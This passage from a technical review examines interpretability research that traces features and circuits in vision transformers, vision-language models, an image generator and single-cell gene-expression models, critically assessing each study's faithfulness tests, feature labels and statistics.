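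The usual way to label a visual feature is to look at the images that activate it most. In early layers this often fails because a feature may be active on only one patch of an image, so the researchers displayed the most active patches beside the full images. One first-layer feature detects L-shaped corners, but only when the grid doesn't split the corner across several patches. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels could therefore switch this feature off without changing the scene.

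People labelled 200 features in each layer of each model, about 6,600 in total. Most early features detect colours, lines and other simple patterns, while later ones detect objects and their parts, such as the foreheads of many kinds of animal. In a blind comparison, the researchers and 16 students with no expertise in interpretability both rated features as easier to interpret than neurons at every layer. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret, partly because some of their features respond to the gap between two objects or to a vanishing point, which a viewer may recognise in the pictures but be unable to describe. This makes automatic labelling harder than it is for text, and a search for a concept by name more likely to miss the right feature.

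The researchers could check curve and position features more objectively, because they could measure exactly when each feature was active. For curves, they generated images containing arcs at many angles and recorded each feature's highest activation at each angle. The curve detectors in ViT's second layer each peaked at a particular angle and together covered the full circle, as in InceptionV1.

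For positions, they calculated how much a feature's activity reveals about where a patch lies. If $f_p$ is how often the feature is active at position $p$, $f$ is how often it is active overall and $T$ is the number of positions, the mutual information is

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p \log\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right]$$

A feature that is equally active everywhere scores 0. One that is always active in the left half of the image and never in the right has $f = 0.5$ and scores $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The researchers counted features scoring above 0.05 as position detectors. Early detectors mark particular rows, columns or patches, while later ones mark vaguer regions. Together they cover the whole image.

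### Replacing the residual stream with features

Ameisen and colleagues' replacement model replaces a language model's MLPs with transcoder features. The residual replacement model instead rewrites the residual stream at each layer as SAE features plus an error node. It treats the attention and MLP computations between two layers as a single step. This keeps the graph small, but an auditor cannot tell from it whether attention or the MLP produced a given effect.

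To shrink the graph further, Kim and colleagues average each feature over all patches. An image with 196 patches has 38,416 pairs of positions through which one feature could affect another, and averaging reduces them to one edge. The graph can then show that a feature for green supports the answer "apple", but not whether the green patches were on the apple or on the grass behind it.

The researchers calculate edges between neighbouring layers as Marks and colleagues did, with a feature's median activation across the dataset in place of its patch value. The metric $m$ is the logit for the class in question minus the average logit across all classes. The circuit grows backwards from the answer:

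1. In the final layer, keep the $k$ features with the largest effect on $m$.
2. In the layer before, add up each feature's edges to the features already kept, and keep the $k$ with the largest totals.
3. Repeat until the first layer.

Step 2 ignores effects that pass outside the circuit. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the circuit already contains a feature for round fruit. A grass feature has edges to the next layer that total 2.0, but only 0.1 of that goes to the round-fruit feature. A curved-outline feature has edges that total 0.8, of which 0.6 goes to the round-fruit feature. Ranking by total effect would select the grass feature, while this procedure selects the curved-outline feature.

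Two technical changes made the method practical. A direct calculation needs a backward pass for every downstream feature at every patch. Kim and colleagues sum over the patches before taking the gradient, which makes the calculation about 200 times faster and reduces it to a few seconds per image. Gradients in vision transformers are also noisy, so they adapted LibraGrad, an existing method that removes or rescales the parts of the backward pass that cause the noise.

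They then measured faithfulness, defined as for the grammar circuits, on 1,500 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the results in percent.

| Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Neurons, with the full method | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Features, ranked by total effect | 64.9 | 58.9 | 50.7 |
| Features, ranked by effect on the circuit | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 |
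| The same, with corrected gradients | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

Correcting the gradients made the largest difference, which is a reason to be cautious about applying plain attribution to images. Features also did much better than neurons.

The 94.1% is a kind of average over eleven circuit sizes, from no features to as many as the largest dictionary contains, and a circuit with every feature is faithful by construction. The circuits that the researchers interpret by eye have only three features per layer. The score is good evidence that the method ranks features well, but it does not show that such a small circuit reproduces most of the model's behaviour. In the completeness tests, removing the chosen features destroyed over 99% of performance on the same kind of average, but removing random features already destroyed 78 to 90%.

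Kim and colleagues also tested the links inside a circuit by removing its nodes in one layer and measuring how much the activations of its later nodes fell. The average drop was about 54%, compared with 31 to 36% for random circuits. An older method that ranks nodes by their effect on later layers did slightly better on this test in two of the three models, but its faithfulness for ViT was only 56.3%. A graph can therefore contain real links and still omit much of what determines the model's answer.

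### Green, round and Granny Smith

One of the small circuits explains how ViT recognises a Granny Smith apple. The circuit's main features detect green in layers 0 to 5. Features for round shapes appear in layer 6 and become more specific to round fruit by layer 8. A feature active only on Granny Smith apples appears in layer 9 and dominates the final classification.

This is a plausible account, but two details in the appendix weaken it. For every feature in the circuit, Kim and colleagues looked for the feature in the next layer with the most similar direction. That feature was always in the circuit too, and between most layers the strongest edge led to it. Much of the graph therefore shows the residual stream carrying the same information forward, as it does by default, rather than new computation. The exceptions are more informative. Between layers 3 and 4, two features seem to combine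 into a third. Their directions have cosine similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 with the third feature's direction, and the sum of their directions has a similarity of 0.62. Between layers 8 and 9, where the Granny Smith feature first appears, the error term seems to contribute substantially, so the step that should join colour and shape is partly unexplained.

The same method can explain an internal feature if the feature's activation replaces the class logit as the metric. For a feature in layer 3 that detects the upper half of a curve, the trace leads back through a curve detector in layer 2 and a line detector in layer 1 to colour contrasts in layer 0. This closely resembles the circuits in InceptionV1, even though the two networks process images very differently. The resemblance suggests that building curves from lines is a good solution that different networks learn in training. Another layer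 3 feature marks the left side of an object. It depends on position detectors that become broader from layer to layer, but also on an error node, so this trace is incomplete.

### Freight cars without graffiti

ImageNet photographs of freight cars often show graffiti, so a classifier can learn to treat graffiti as a sign of a freight car. Kim and colleagues used their circuits to remove this cue and six similar ones, including eucalyptus for koalas and bird feeders for hummingbirds. For each class, they took one image that contained the cue, built a circuit with three features per layer, identified the misleading feature by eye and set it to zero. In the freight car circuit, the layer 9 features for graffiti, containers and wheels all fed into the final freight car feature.

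They measured the effect by testing how well the model's score for a class separates real examples from images that contain only the cue, such as graffiti on a wall. The average AUC (the probability that a real example scores higher than a misleading image) rose from 0.854 to 0.904. SpuFix, an existing method that analyses all the training images of each class, reached 0.917. One feature found in one image thus gave about four fifths of SpuFix's improvement.

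Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%, but accuracy on the seven classes could have fallen much more. ImageNet has 1,000 classes with 50 validation images each, so a fall of 0.1 points is about 50 images. The seven classes have only 350 images between them, so their accuracy would have dropped considerably if most of the errors were there. As with SHIFT, the researchers knew the cues in advance, because earlier work had listed them. The experiment therefore shows only that a circuit can locate a known cue with few resources.

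### When TopK attribution is linear

An icon of a burning face can mean "angry", an abstract concept that can't be photographed directly. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) ask whether vision transformers recognise such concepts through concrete ones like fire. They collected 269,610 icons for 1,355 abstract concepts and trained a transcoder for each MLP in CLIP and DINOv2.

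Ding and colleagues' transcoders use TopK, which complicates the edge formula. A feature's pre-activation is its value before TopK keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. If a feature survives, its activation equals its pre-activation, so an earlier feature's contribution is linear, as in Dunefsky and colleagues' transcoders. This holds only while the same features remain selected. Suppose $k = 2$ and three features have pre-activations of 5, 3 and 2.9. TopK keeps the 5 and the 3. If an auditor removes a source that contributed 0.5 to the second feature, the formula predicts that its activation will fall from 3 to 2.5. But 2.5 is less than 2.9, so the second feature drops to 0 and the third rises from 0 to 2.9. The edge correctly describes how the model computed the original value but gives the wrong prediction for the intervention. TopK can switch a feature off because another feature's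 input rises, whereas a plain ReLU does so only when the feature's own input falls. Ding and colleagues also make the approximation of treating normalisation as a fixed rescaling.

The transcoders are also not very sparse. Each layer has 49,152 features, of which 1,024 are active on each token. That is only 2% of the dictionary, but it is more than the 768 numbers in the MLP output being reconstructed. The transcoders explain 92% of the variance in CLIP's MLP outputs, but a decoder using so many directions can express almost any output, so this is weaker evidence for the features than the same figure from a sparser dictionary.

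### From fire to anger

Ding and colleagues build a separate circuit for each image. They start with a mass of 1 at the abstract concept and pass it backwards, dividing each node's mass among its sources in proportion to their positive edges. If fire contributes 3 to "angry" and a face contributes 1, fire receives 0.75 and the face 0.25. They ignore negative edges, so a feature that reduced "angry" would be missing from the circuit. The circuits have 162 features on average, ranging from 16 to 643.

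Because there were so many features to label, the researchers had a language model list the visible contents of every icon, then matched each feature to the words whose presence correlated with its activity. When labelling features on a particular icon, they discarded words for things the icon did not contain, so a feature that responds to both red things and circles is labelled "red" on a red square. This handles mixed features sensibly, but it also makes the labels look more convincing than they should, because even a poorly understood feature will be named after something in the picture.

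In both models, features for simple visual properties such as colour and shape dominate the circuits at every depth, while features for objects and meanings become more prominent in later layers. CLIP handles icons with written words differently. In one path to "bang", features for black strokes lead to a cartoon-like feature and then to one for lettering. This progression from strokes to lettering is much less clear in DINOv2, which was not trained on captions.

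Three people judged 300 strong links between a concrete feature and an abstract concept to check that the intermediate concepts relate to the answer. Where a majority agreed, the feature had a specific relation to the concept in 74.6% of the links, compared with 22.9% when the researchers paired features with the wrong concepts. Only 45.6% were of the kind the researchers had predicted, in which one thing stands for another closely associated with it.

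The researchers then added random noise to the features on the strongest paths. At a fairly high noise level, disturbing half of the circuit's mass made the correct concept about seven times less likely, while the same noise on random features had almost no effect. The selected features therefore matter for the answer. But noise disrupts everything a feature does, so the test does not show that fire leads to "angry" because of its meaning. A more convincing test would be to replace the fire features with heart features and check whether the answer moves towards "love", similar to how Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas for California.

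### Mars, Earth and a sixth finger

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran such a swap on Gemma-3-4b-it, a small open model from Google that takes images and text as input. A vision encoder cuts the image into 4,096 patches and condenses them into 256 image tokens, which enter a 34-layer language model alongside the words of the prompt. The researchers trained a transcoder for each of the language model's MLPs and built attribution graphs in the usual way, except that image tokens can attend to one another in both directions.

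The graphs start at the image tokens, so they don't show what the encoder computes. A token may also combine information from several parts of the image. To find out which parts, Yang and colleagues multiplied together the attention patterns of the encoder's last layers, but the maps sometimes failed to show the relevant region. Building the graph for a simple question took 20 minutes on one H100, but running enough images to interpret its roughly 1,000 features took 20 hours. Many of these features were near-duplicates, perhaps because an image token carries more information than a word.

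In one example, the model received a picture of Mars with the prompt "This is the planet". The resulting graph begins with visual features for planets in general and leads through more specific ones to a feature that responds to both the word "Mars" and the planet's appearance. That feature contributes most to the output "Mars". Features that combine images and words appeared only from about layer 20 onward. The planet features also activated features for rockets and space shuttles, though the picture contained neither.

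The researchers then built a second graph from a picture of Earth. In the Mars picture, they suppressed the middle-layer visual features for Mars and activated the corresponding Earth features. The later features and the model's answer changed to Earth. As with Texas and California, such a specific change is good evidence for the graph. However, Yang and colleagues intervened on a model whose MLPs they had replaced with transcoders, so the result may not fully apply to Gemma itself. They also judged the results by inspection and did not report how often a swap succeeded.

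Another graph traced a familiar error, in which the model was shown a hand with six fingers and answered that there were five. The logit for "6" was no higher than the logits for unrelated digits such as 7 or 1. In the graph, the image activated a feature that represents a hand together with the number five, and this feature led directly to the answer. The researchers found no feature for six objects, although they had found features for groups of three on an addition problem. They conclude that the model probably associates hands with five instead of counting. Either the encoder fails to convey the extra finger or the language model does not use that information.

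An auditor can't use the graph to distinguish between these explanations, because it does not include the encoder. The auditor could train a probe to count fingers from the 256 image tokens. If the probe succeeded, the tokens would contain the information and the error would come from the language model. The auditor could also suppress the hand-and-five feature. If the answer changed to six, the model would have a count that the association normally overrides.

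### Which patches a caption depends on

In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) studied the same Gemma model but intervened on the image instead of the features. They chose a word from the model's caption, such as a noun, and scored each image patch by summing the attributions of its features to that word across all layers. They then zeroed out the ten highest-scoring patches and measured how far the word's probability fell.

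When a caption word names something in the photograph, the traced circuit runs from a few image patches, usually on the object itself, through features in successive layers to the word. Zeroing out the patches identified using transcoders lowered the word's probability more than zeroing out those identified using SAEs with the same number of active features. Damianos and colleagues illustrate this with individual photographs, so it is hard to tell how large or consistent the advantage is. The test shows that the patches matter for the word, which a method without features could also establish, but it doesn't check whether their influence passes through the features in between.

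As a control, the researchers paired photographs with questions that do not need them, such as "What is 20 + 30?" Zeroing out the highest-scoring patches had almost no effect, but that would be true of any patches if the model ignores the photograph. The traced circuits are better evidence that the method did not falsely attribute the answer to the image, because they contained very few connections from the image to the answer.

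The researchers also tested whether the shape of a circuit can be used to detect when the model is describing something that isn't there. For 150 answers, 100 of which GPT-5 had labelled as hallucinated, they calculated five properties of each circuit, such as the length of its paths and how evenly activity was spread across features. The differences were small. Paths spanned an average of 64.5 token positions for hallucinated answers and 69.6 for correct ones, and this gap could partly reflect the lengths of the prompts and answers. A classifier using all five properties had an AUC of 0.68, against 0.55 for random guessing. That is far too inaccurate for checking individual answers, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

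Labels also remain a problem. Of the 40,960 features in a layer's dictionary, only four were active on a single distinct word or word piece, which is not worrying because a feature for dogs should be active on "dog", "puppy" and "terrier". However, 45 features were active on all 2,413 words and word pieces in the test, which is worrying because nobody can learn much from a feature that is always active.

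### Tracing a feature while an image forms

An image generator has no next token or class logit at which to end a graph, and it runs several times to produce one output. FLUX.1, an open generator, starts from random noise and removes some of it at each denoising step, guided by a text prompt. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) adapted circuit tracing to this process, mostly in a version of FLUX.1 run with four steps.

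The model's first 19 blocks process the prompt and the image in separate streams, which have their own MLPs and exchange information through shared attention. Mazur and colleagues trained one transcoder per stream in each of these blocks they traced. Because an MLP receives very different inputs early and late in denoising, they also gave each transcoder the current denoising step. Without it, the text-stream transcoders had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

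Since there is no single output to explain, each graph ends at one feature, at one position in the image and one denoising step. An auditor might choose a feature for a cat's eyes at the place where the eyes are forming. In the graph, the feature's pre-activation equals a constant plus the sum of its incoming edges, which come from earlier features in both streams, error nodes, the prompt's tokens and the noisy image. Using the pre-activation lets an auditor investigate a feature that failed to activate, which the graphs for language models usually leave out. Suppose a user requests a blue banana, but the feature for blue stays inactive on the fruit. With made-up numbers and a constant of 0, the word "blue" might contribute 0.8 and features for bananas $-1.2$, for a total of $-0.4$. The graph would then show that the word "blue" had reached the feature but that the banana features had outweighed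 it.

A complete graph over 1,024 image positions and 512 text positions would require far too much computation. The algorithm therefore expands only the most influential nodes, using up to 1,000 backward passes, which takes about 40 minutes on an H100. The resulting graph for a feature in the image stream typically has about 10,000 nodes. Merging the copies of each feature at different positions reduces this to about 1,000, though opposing effects at two positions may then cancel out. Pruning removes more than half of the remaining nodes.

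Each graph covers one denoising step, so the researchers compare graphs from different steps to follow the process over time. The features depend mainly on the prompt early in generation and mainly on the partly formed image later. Others had already established this shift, so finding it here serves as a check on the method. The researchers also found a shift in the same direction in two other generators.

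The researchers tested their explanations by strengthening, weakening or reversing features during generation and looking at the final image. In ten of these experiments, people compared pairs of images made with and without the intervention, without knowing which was which, and chose from a fixed set of answers. Three people judged each pair in five of these experiments and agreed well. These blind comparisons are a clear improvement on inspecting a few outputs, as Yang and colleagues did. The researchers also built about 150 graphs and kept those that suggested a testable explanation, whether or not the test later succeeded, which reduces the risk that they published only their successes.

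The most useful experiment for an auditor tests whether the graph was needed. The generator tends to give an object its usual colour even when the prompt specifies another. The researchers tried to correct this by intervening on the target feature alone, on features from the graph, or on the same number of features that were simply active at the same time. Intervening on the graph features fixed the colour more often than intervening on the target feature alone, and it destroyed the object less often than intervening on the co-active features.

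The second comparison, with a list of co-active features, is evidence that tracing adds something beyond activity, because an SAE could also have supplied that list. The reported advantage of tracing over the list is that it avoids damage, not that it fixes the colour more often. The interventions show that the traced features can change the picture, but the graphs stop after 16 of the model's 57 blocks, so the route from those features to the finished pixels is still untraced.

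## Tracing features in single-cell biology models

The interventions on image models test only whether a trace describes the model accurately. With models of living cells, researchers can also test whether the model matches reality, because biologists can silence a gene in real cells and measure what changes. In March 2026, Ihor Kendiukhov of the University of Tübingen published three preprints that trace features in such models and compare some of the results with gene-silencing experiments.

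### What Geneformer and scGPT read and predict

Almost all the cells in a body carry the same genes but use them to different degrees. When a cell uses a gene, it copies the gene into RNA. Single-cell sequencing counts these copies for every gene in one cell, and the counts form the cell's expression profile. Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on tens of millions of these profiles, with genes instead of words as tokens.

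Geneformer receives a cell's genes ranked by expression, without their expression levels. scGPT receives the levels as well. Both models are trained to predict hidden genes from the rest of the profile. Researchers then adapt them to other tasks, such as naming a cell's type or predicting how it will respond when a gene is silenced. A model can name a cell's type from which genes tend to be expressed together, but to predict a response it needs information about which genes affect which others.

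### An atlas of features

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained a TopK SAE on the residual stream at each layer of Geneformer and scGPT, with 32 features active for each gene in a cell. The Geneformer SAEs used data from K562 cells, a leukaemia cell line, and the scGPT SAEs used data from immune, kidney and lung cells.

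| | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 18 | 12 |
| Features per layer | 4,608 | 2,048 |
| Features in use, all layers | 82,525 | 24,527 |
| Average variance explained | 81.7% | 90.2% |
| Features with a biological label | 52.4% | 31.0% |

To label a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes on which it was most active and tested whether biological databases list unusually many of them under the same process. One first-layer feature is most active on CDK1, CDC20, DLGAP5 and PBK, so its label is "cell cycle". This method takes less judgement than labelling features from text or pictures, but it can only identify processes that the databases already contain.

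The atlas also includes a check against real cells. Replogle and others had used CRISPRi, a method that suppresses a chosen gene, to silence about 2,000 genes, one at a time, in K562 cells. Kendiukhov ran Geneformer on cells with 100 of these genes silenced, using 20 cells for each gene. Of the 100 genes, 48 code for transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off, and a database lists some of the genes each one controls. Silencing changed at least one layer 11 feature for 92 of the 100 genes, but the changed features matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors, a perturbation specificity of 6.2%.

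If each factor's test had the usual 5% false-positive rate, chance alone would produce two or three matches. Kendiukhov repeated the test with a dictionary trained on several tissues and got five matches, none among the original three. Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer's representations are the limitation, not the dictionary. The lack of overlap also suggests most of the matches are accidental. Still, the test could easily have missed real regulatory knowledge, because on average fewer than three features responded to each silenced gene and the database lists only a fraction of the true targets. The test also didn't require Geneformer to predict anything, since the profile of a silenced cell already contains the effects of the silencing.

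### Ablating one feature and measuring all later ones

The atlas shows which features exist but not how they affect one another. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, addresses this by ablating one feature at a time. The main experiment has 120 starting features in Geneformer, the 30 with the strongest biological labels at each of layers 0, 5, 11 and 15. For each starting feature, the procedure covers 200 K562 cells:

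1. Run the model normally and record the activations at every layer.
2. Set the starting feature to zero, and add only the resulting difference to the original activation, so that the error term stays in place.
3. Run the remaining layers on the edited activation.
4. Encode both versions of each later layer with that layer's SAE, and record the change $\Delta$ in every feature.
5. Calculate the effect size $d = \bar{\Delta}/s$, the average change divided by a standard deviation, and the consistency, which is the share of cells where the change has the same sign as the average.
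6. Keep an edge if $|d| > 0.5$ and the consistency is above 0.7.

Suppose a later feature falls by 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and falls in 180 of the 200 cells. Then $d = -1.5$ and the consistency is 0.9, so the edge stays.

This method measures effects instead of estimating them from gradients, so it avoids the errors of those estimates. It took 7.5 hours on an Apple computer for the 120 features. However, an edge includes the effect through every route, whereas the edges of attribution graphs and sparse feature circuits include only the direct effect.

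Kendiukhov calls $s$ a pooled standard deviation, but the procedure stores only the mean and variance of the changes, so $s$ seems to be the standard deviation of the changes. If so, the effect size $d$ measures how consistent the changes are, not how large. A fall of 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.002 also gives $d = -1.5$, so a dense graph of "strong" edges could consist largely of tiny effects.

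Kendiukhov ran the procedure four times with different combinations of models, cells and dictionaries. The last column covers only edges where both features have a label.

| Model and cells | Dictionary | Starting features | Edges | Ablation lowered the target | Features share a biological term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneformer, K562 | K562 | 120 | 52,116 | 80.1% | 52.9% |
| Geneformer, K562 | K562 and other tissues | 90 | 8,298 | 79.9% | 68.8% |
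| Geneformer, other tissues | K562 and other tissues | 90 | 5,098 | 89.4% | 68.5% |
| scGPT, other tissues | Other tissues | 90 | 31,380 | 65.5% | 53.0% |

### Signs and totals

In Kendiukhov's main experiment, ablating the source feature lowered the target for about 80% of edges. Kendiukhov calls these edges "inhibitory" and concludes that inhibition dominates both models, but such a result ordinarily means that the source was supporting the target. Kendiukhov's own explanation, that later features depend on information from earlier ones, also describes support.

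The other 20%, where ablation raises the target, are not clear evidence of suppression either. With TopK, which Ding and colleagues' transcoders use, a feature's activation can rise simply because another feature has dropped out.

The edge counts are also inconsistent. The four starting layers have 73,769, 41,684, 30,981 and 18,438 edges, which add up to 164,872, over three times the stated total of 52,116. Kendiukhov describes the full graph as the union of the edges from these layers, but every edge starts in exactly one layer, so taking the union should not remove any. For scGPT, the layer counts add up to 102,547 edges, but the stated total is 31,380. One scGPT feature supposedly affects 6,494 others, although the whole graph has only 1,960 distinct targets. An unstated filter or a different way of counting might explain the gaps, but until someone identifies the cause, readers can't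 tell which edges the percentages in the table describe.

### From DNA damage to cell-cycle arrest

A cell that detects damage to its DNA normally stops dividing until it has repaired the damage. Kendiukhov's most prominent circuit seems to follow this sequence. A feature for the response to DNA damage in layer 0 leads to a similar one in layer 5 ($d = -3.84$), which leads to a layer 17 feature for the G2/M transition, when a cell starts to divide ($d = -2.66$). This circuit comes from the second run in the table, so its edges are not among the 52,116.

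The sign of the effect makes this interpretation doubtful. Ablating the damage feature lowers the activation of the feature for entering division, so the damage feature normally raises it. If the circuit represented a halt in division, we would expect the damage feature to suppress the division feature. The division feature's label might also cover genes that block the transition, which would make the sign less of a problem. But a simpler explanation is that cells preparing to divide use many repair genes and division genes together, and Geneformer has learned to predict one group from the other.

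Kendiukhov also found an edge from layer 0 to layer 17 ($d = -2.30$) and describes it as a connection that bypasses layer 5. But ablating the layer 0 feature also changes the layer 5 feature, so the measured effect includes the route through layer 5. Isolating a bypass would require ablating the layer 0 feature while holding the layer 5 feature at its normal value.

The order of the layers is weak evidence too. Kendiukhov counted 300 edges from DNA damage features to cell-cycle features, found that all run from earlier to later layers, and concluded that the model's layers follow the biological order. But the procedure measures effects only in later layers, so every edge in the graph runs from an earlier layer to a later one. The relevant comparison is with the number of edges from early cell-cycle features to later DNA damage features.

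The feature labels are also unstable. In the main experiment, a "DNA repair" feature in layer 0 has a strong edge to a feature for the kinetochore, the structure that attaches chromosomes to the machinery that separates them. The atlas labels the layer 0 feature "cell cycle" because of CDK1 and CDC20. Under that label, the edge connects two aspects of cell division and doesn't involve DNA damage.

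### How many shared terms to expect by chance

In the main experiment, 16,507 of the 31,176 edges between labelled features (52.9%) connect features that share at least one biological term. Kendiukhov says this is far above chance because there are thousands of possible terms, but gives no baseline. Chance could produce a high figure because the starting features are the ones with the most extensive labels, and some of them share over 140 terms with a single target.

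A rough calculation with made-up numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a starting feature has 150 of 3,000 possible terms, or 5%. A target with eight random terms, about the average for a labelled Geneformer feature, has a probability of $1 - 0.95^8 \approx 0.34$ of sharing at least one term with the starting feature. With 15 terms, the probability is 0.54. Real databases also contain broad terms that apply to many features, which raises the probability further.

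Another result in the table suggests that the share mainly reflects how many terms the dictionary's features have. With the mixed-tissue dictionary, the share was 68.8% for K562 cells and 68.5% for cells from other tissues, although the number and strength of the edges differed considerably. A proper baseline would keep every feature's terms and randomly reassign the targets among the sources.

Kendiukhov did run a permutation test on a different claim, that Geneformer and scGPT connect the same pairs of biological processes. The models shared 1,142 pairs, compared with about 107 for random labels. This is better evidence that the circuits are not specific to one model. But both models learned from large collections of cells in which many of the same genes rise and fall together, so they could share those associations without either having learned what causes them.

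Kendiukhov also presents 80.5% of the labelled edges across the four runs as candidate discoveries, because they connect processes that the databases do not link. If these edges count as discoveries and the ones that match the databases count as confirmation, no edge can count against the method. Processes that share at least three genes were supposed to count as linked, yet one of the leading candidates connects two processes that share 43.

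### What the labelled starting features left out

A graph traced only from features with extensive labels will look like known biology, whatever the rest of the model does. To measure this bias, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) traced every feature in Geneformer's layer 5 that was active often enough, labeled or not, for a total of 4,065. The tracing took 17.7 hours, with 20 cells per feature and measurements at layers 6, 11 and 17. It produced 1,393,850 edges, an average of 343 per feature, and 72 features had more than 1,000.

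Eight of the 20 most connected features (40%) have no biological label, so the original selection could not have included them. This is slightly below the share among all the traced features, about 46% of which have no label. Whether a feature has a label therefore seems only weakly related to how connected it is, and Kendiukhov goes too far in describing the graph as dominated by unlabelled hubs.

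Selecting labelled features biased the picture of what the edges mean, but had little effect on how many edges each feature seemed to have. In the earlier tracing, labelled features in layer 5 averaged about 191 edges to layer 6 and 62 to layer 17. In the exhaustive map, the averages for all features are 171 and 63. Kendiukhov reports a much larger difference, 1,737 edges per feature against 343, but that comparison attributes all 52,116 edges to 30 starting features when there were 120. It also compares 12 later layers with three.

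An auditor can reduce this bias by choosing starting features by their effect on the output and labelling them afterwards. Many important features will then have no label, so the auditor will have to report part of the circuit as unexplained.

The exhaustive map can also contain false edges. With 20 cells, random variation alone can push $|d|$ above 0.5 about 4% of the time, and each starting feature has almost 14,000 possible targets. The consistency rule removes some of these false edges, and the similar averages in the 200-cell experiment suggest that false edges are not the majority.

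The claim of massive redundancy comes from a smaller experiment in the same paper. Kendiukhov ablated eight sets of three features, both separately and together, and calculated

$$R = \frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|}$$

The ratio averaged 0.59 for features from the same biological pathway, and an earlier experiment had given 0.74 for pairs. Kendiukhov takes these low ratios to mean that the features carry much the same information. But if $s$ is the standard deviation of the changes, features with no redundancy can produce nearly the same numbers. Suppose each of three features lowers a target by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the effects are independent. Together they lower it by 3 on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3}$, so $d$ is 1.73 and $R = 1.73/3 = 0.58$. For two features, the ratio is 0.71. In some sets, ablating the third feature after the other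 two had almost no further effect, which is better evidence of redundancy. Comparing average changes instead of values of $d$ would show whether the features are redundant.

### The check against gene silencing

The tracing study includes a larger check against the CRISPRi data. For each edge, Kendiukhov paired each of the source feature's ten main genes with each of the target feature's, which gives up to 100 predictions per edge. If ablating the source feature lowered the target feature, silencing the source gene in a real cell should lower the target gene's expression.

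For the 282,250 pairs with suitable data, the predicted direction was right 56.4% of the time. The predicted strength barely correlated with the measured strength (Spearman correlation of 0.038). For each of 599 silenced genes, Kendiukhov also tested whether the genes that responded included unusually many of the predicted targets. This was true for 36 silenced genes at the 5% level, and chance alone would give about 30.

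Kendiukhov compares the 56.4% with a chance level of 50%, which is right only if increases and decreases are equally common. Suppose 80% of the predictions are decreases, as in the main experiment, and 60% of the measured changes are decreases. Predictions paired with measurements at random would then agree in $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 56\%$ of cases. The share of decreases in the CRISPRi data would show whether 56.4% is better than chance. Restricting the test to connections found in both models raised the accuracy only to 57.3%, so agreement between models is a poor sign that a prediction about genes is correct.

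### Why a real circuit can be wrong about biology

Suppose a transcription factor switches on two genes, A and B, and neither affects the other. In ordinary cells, A and B rise and fall together, so a model can use A to fill in B. Ablating the model's feature for A will then lower its feature for B, and the edge between the two features is a real part of the model's computation. But when a biologist silences A in a living cell, B stays the same because the transcription factor is still active.

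Geneformer's training does little to make it distinguish this case from one in which A controls B, because either pattern helps equally to fill in missing genes. The ablation therefore tests what the model computes, while the gene-silencing experiment tests whether that computation matches how genes control one another. A failed prediction about cells does not refute the trace, but it is a reason not to rely on the model to predict the effects of an intervention. The failure may not matter to researchers who use the model only to recognise cell types.

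Translating features into genes adds another source of error. An edge between two features describes patterns across many genes, and it could be accurate even if most of the 100 gene pairs derived from it are wrong. The poor results are therefore stronger evidence against using these circuits to choose genes for an experiment than against the circuits themselves.

Other evidence suggests that the models mainly learn which genes occur together. Kendiukhov's companion study, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), reaches the same conclusion about attention weights, and simple baselines that score each gene separately did better than the attention links. But in one test, removing the MLP outputs of three consecutive layers changed the result by 0.0000, which is hard to believe. Kendiukhov concludes from such null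 results that features matter where whole components do not. It seems more likely that the measure was insensitive or that the edit did not work.

*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) trains scGPT from scratch on simulated cells with 128 genes and a regulatory network that the researchers specified. They can therefore compare attributions with the true network instead of an incomplete database of which genes control which. The model captured the main direction of the response to a perturbation, with a correlation of 0.704, but its error across all genes was larger than that of a baseline that always predicts the average perturbed cell. An auditor should therefore check the model's predictions against such a baseline before trying to explain them.

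### Transcoders for a model that reads genes as text

In *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (September 2025), Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues applied transcoders to Cell2Sentence, a language model that receives a cell as a list of gene names. They trained one transcoder for each MLP on data from human hearts and traced features through the weights, as Dunefsky and colleagues had done for GPT-2. This method separates direct contributions from indirect ones and can explain the model's computation on a single cell, whereas Kendiukhov's edges combine all routes and are averaged over 200 cells.

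The transcoders imitate the model rather poorly. Replacing all the MLPs with transcoders raised the validation loss from 2.48 to 4.63, while removing the MLPs raised it to 12.67. The increase of 2.15 means that, with the transcoders, the model assigns the correct token on average about a ninth of the probability it did before ($e^{-2.15} \approx 0.12$).

The features also tend to reflect spelling. The researchers examined 20 features from layer 12 and judged that seven matched a particular gene or gene family. One of these responds to the letters "PSD" in the gene name PSD3. Others respond to a trailing "2" or to the "NA" that begins NAALADL2 and NAIP, so they group genes only because their names look alike. Geneformer and scGPT don't have this problem because they represent each gene as a single token.

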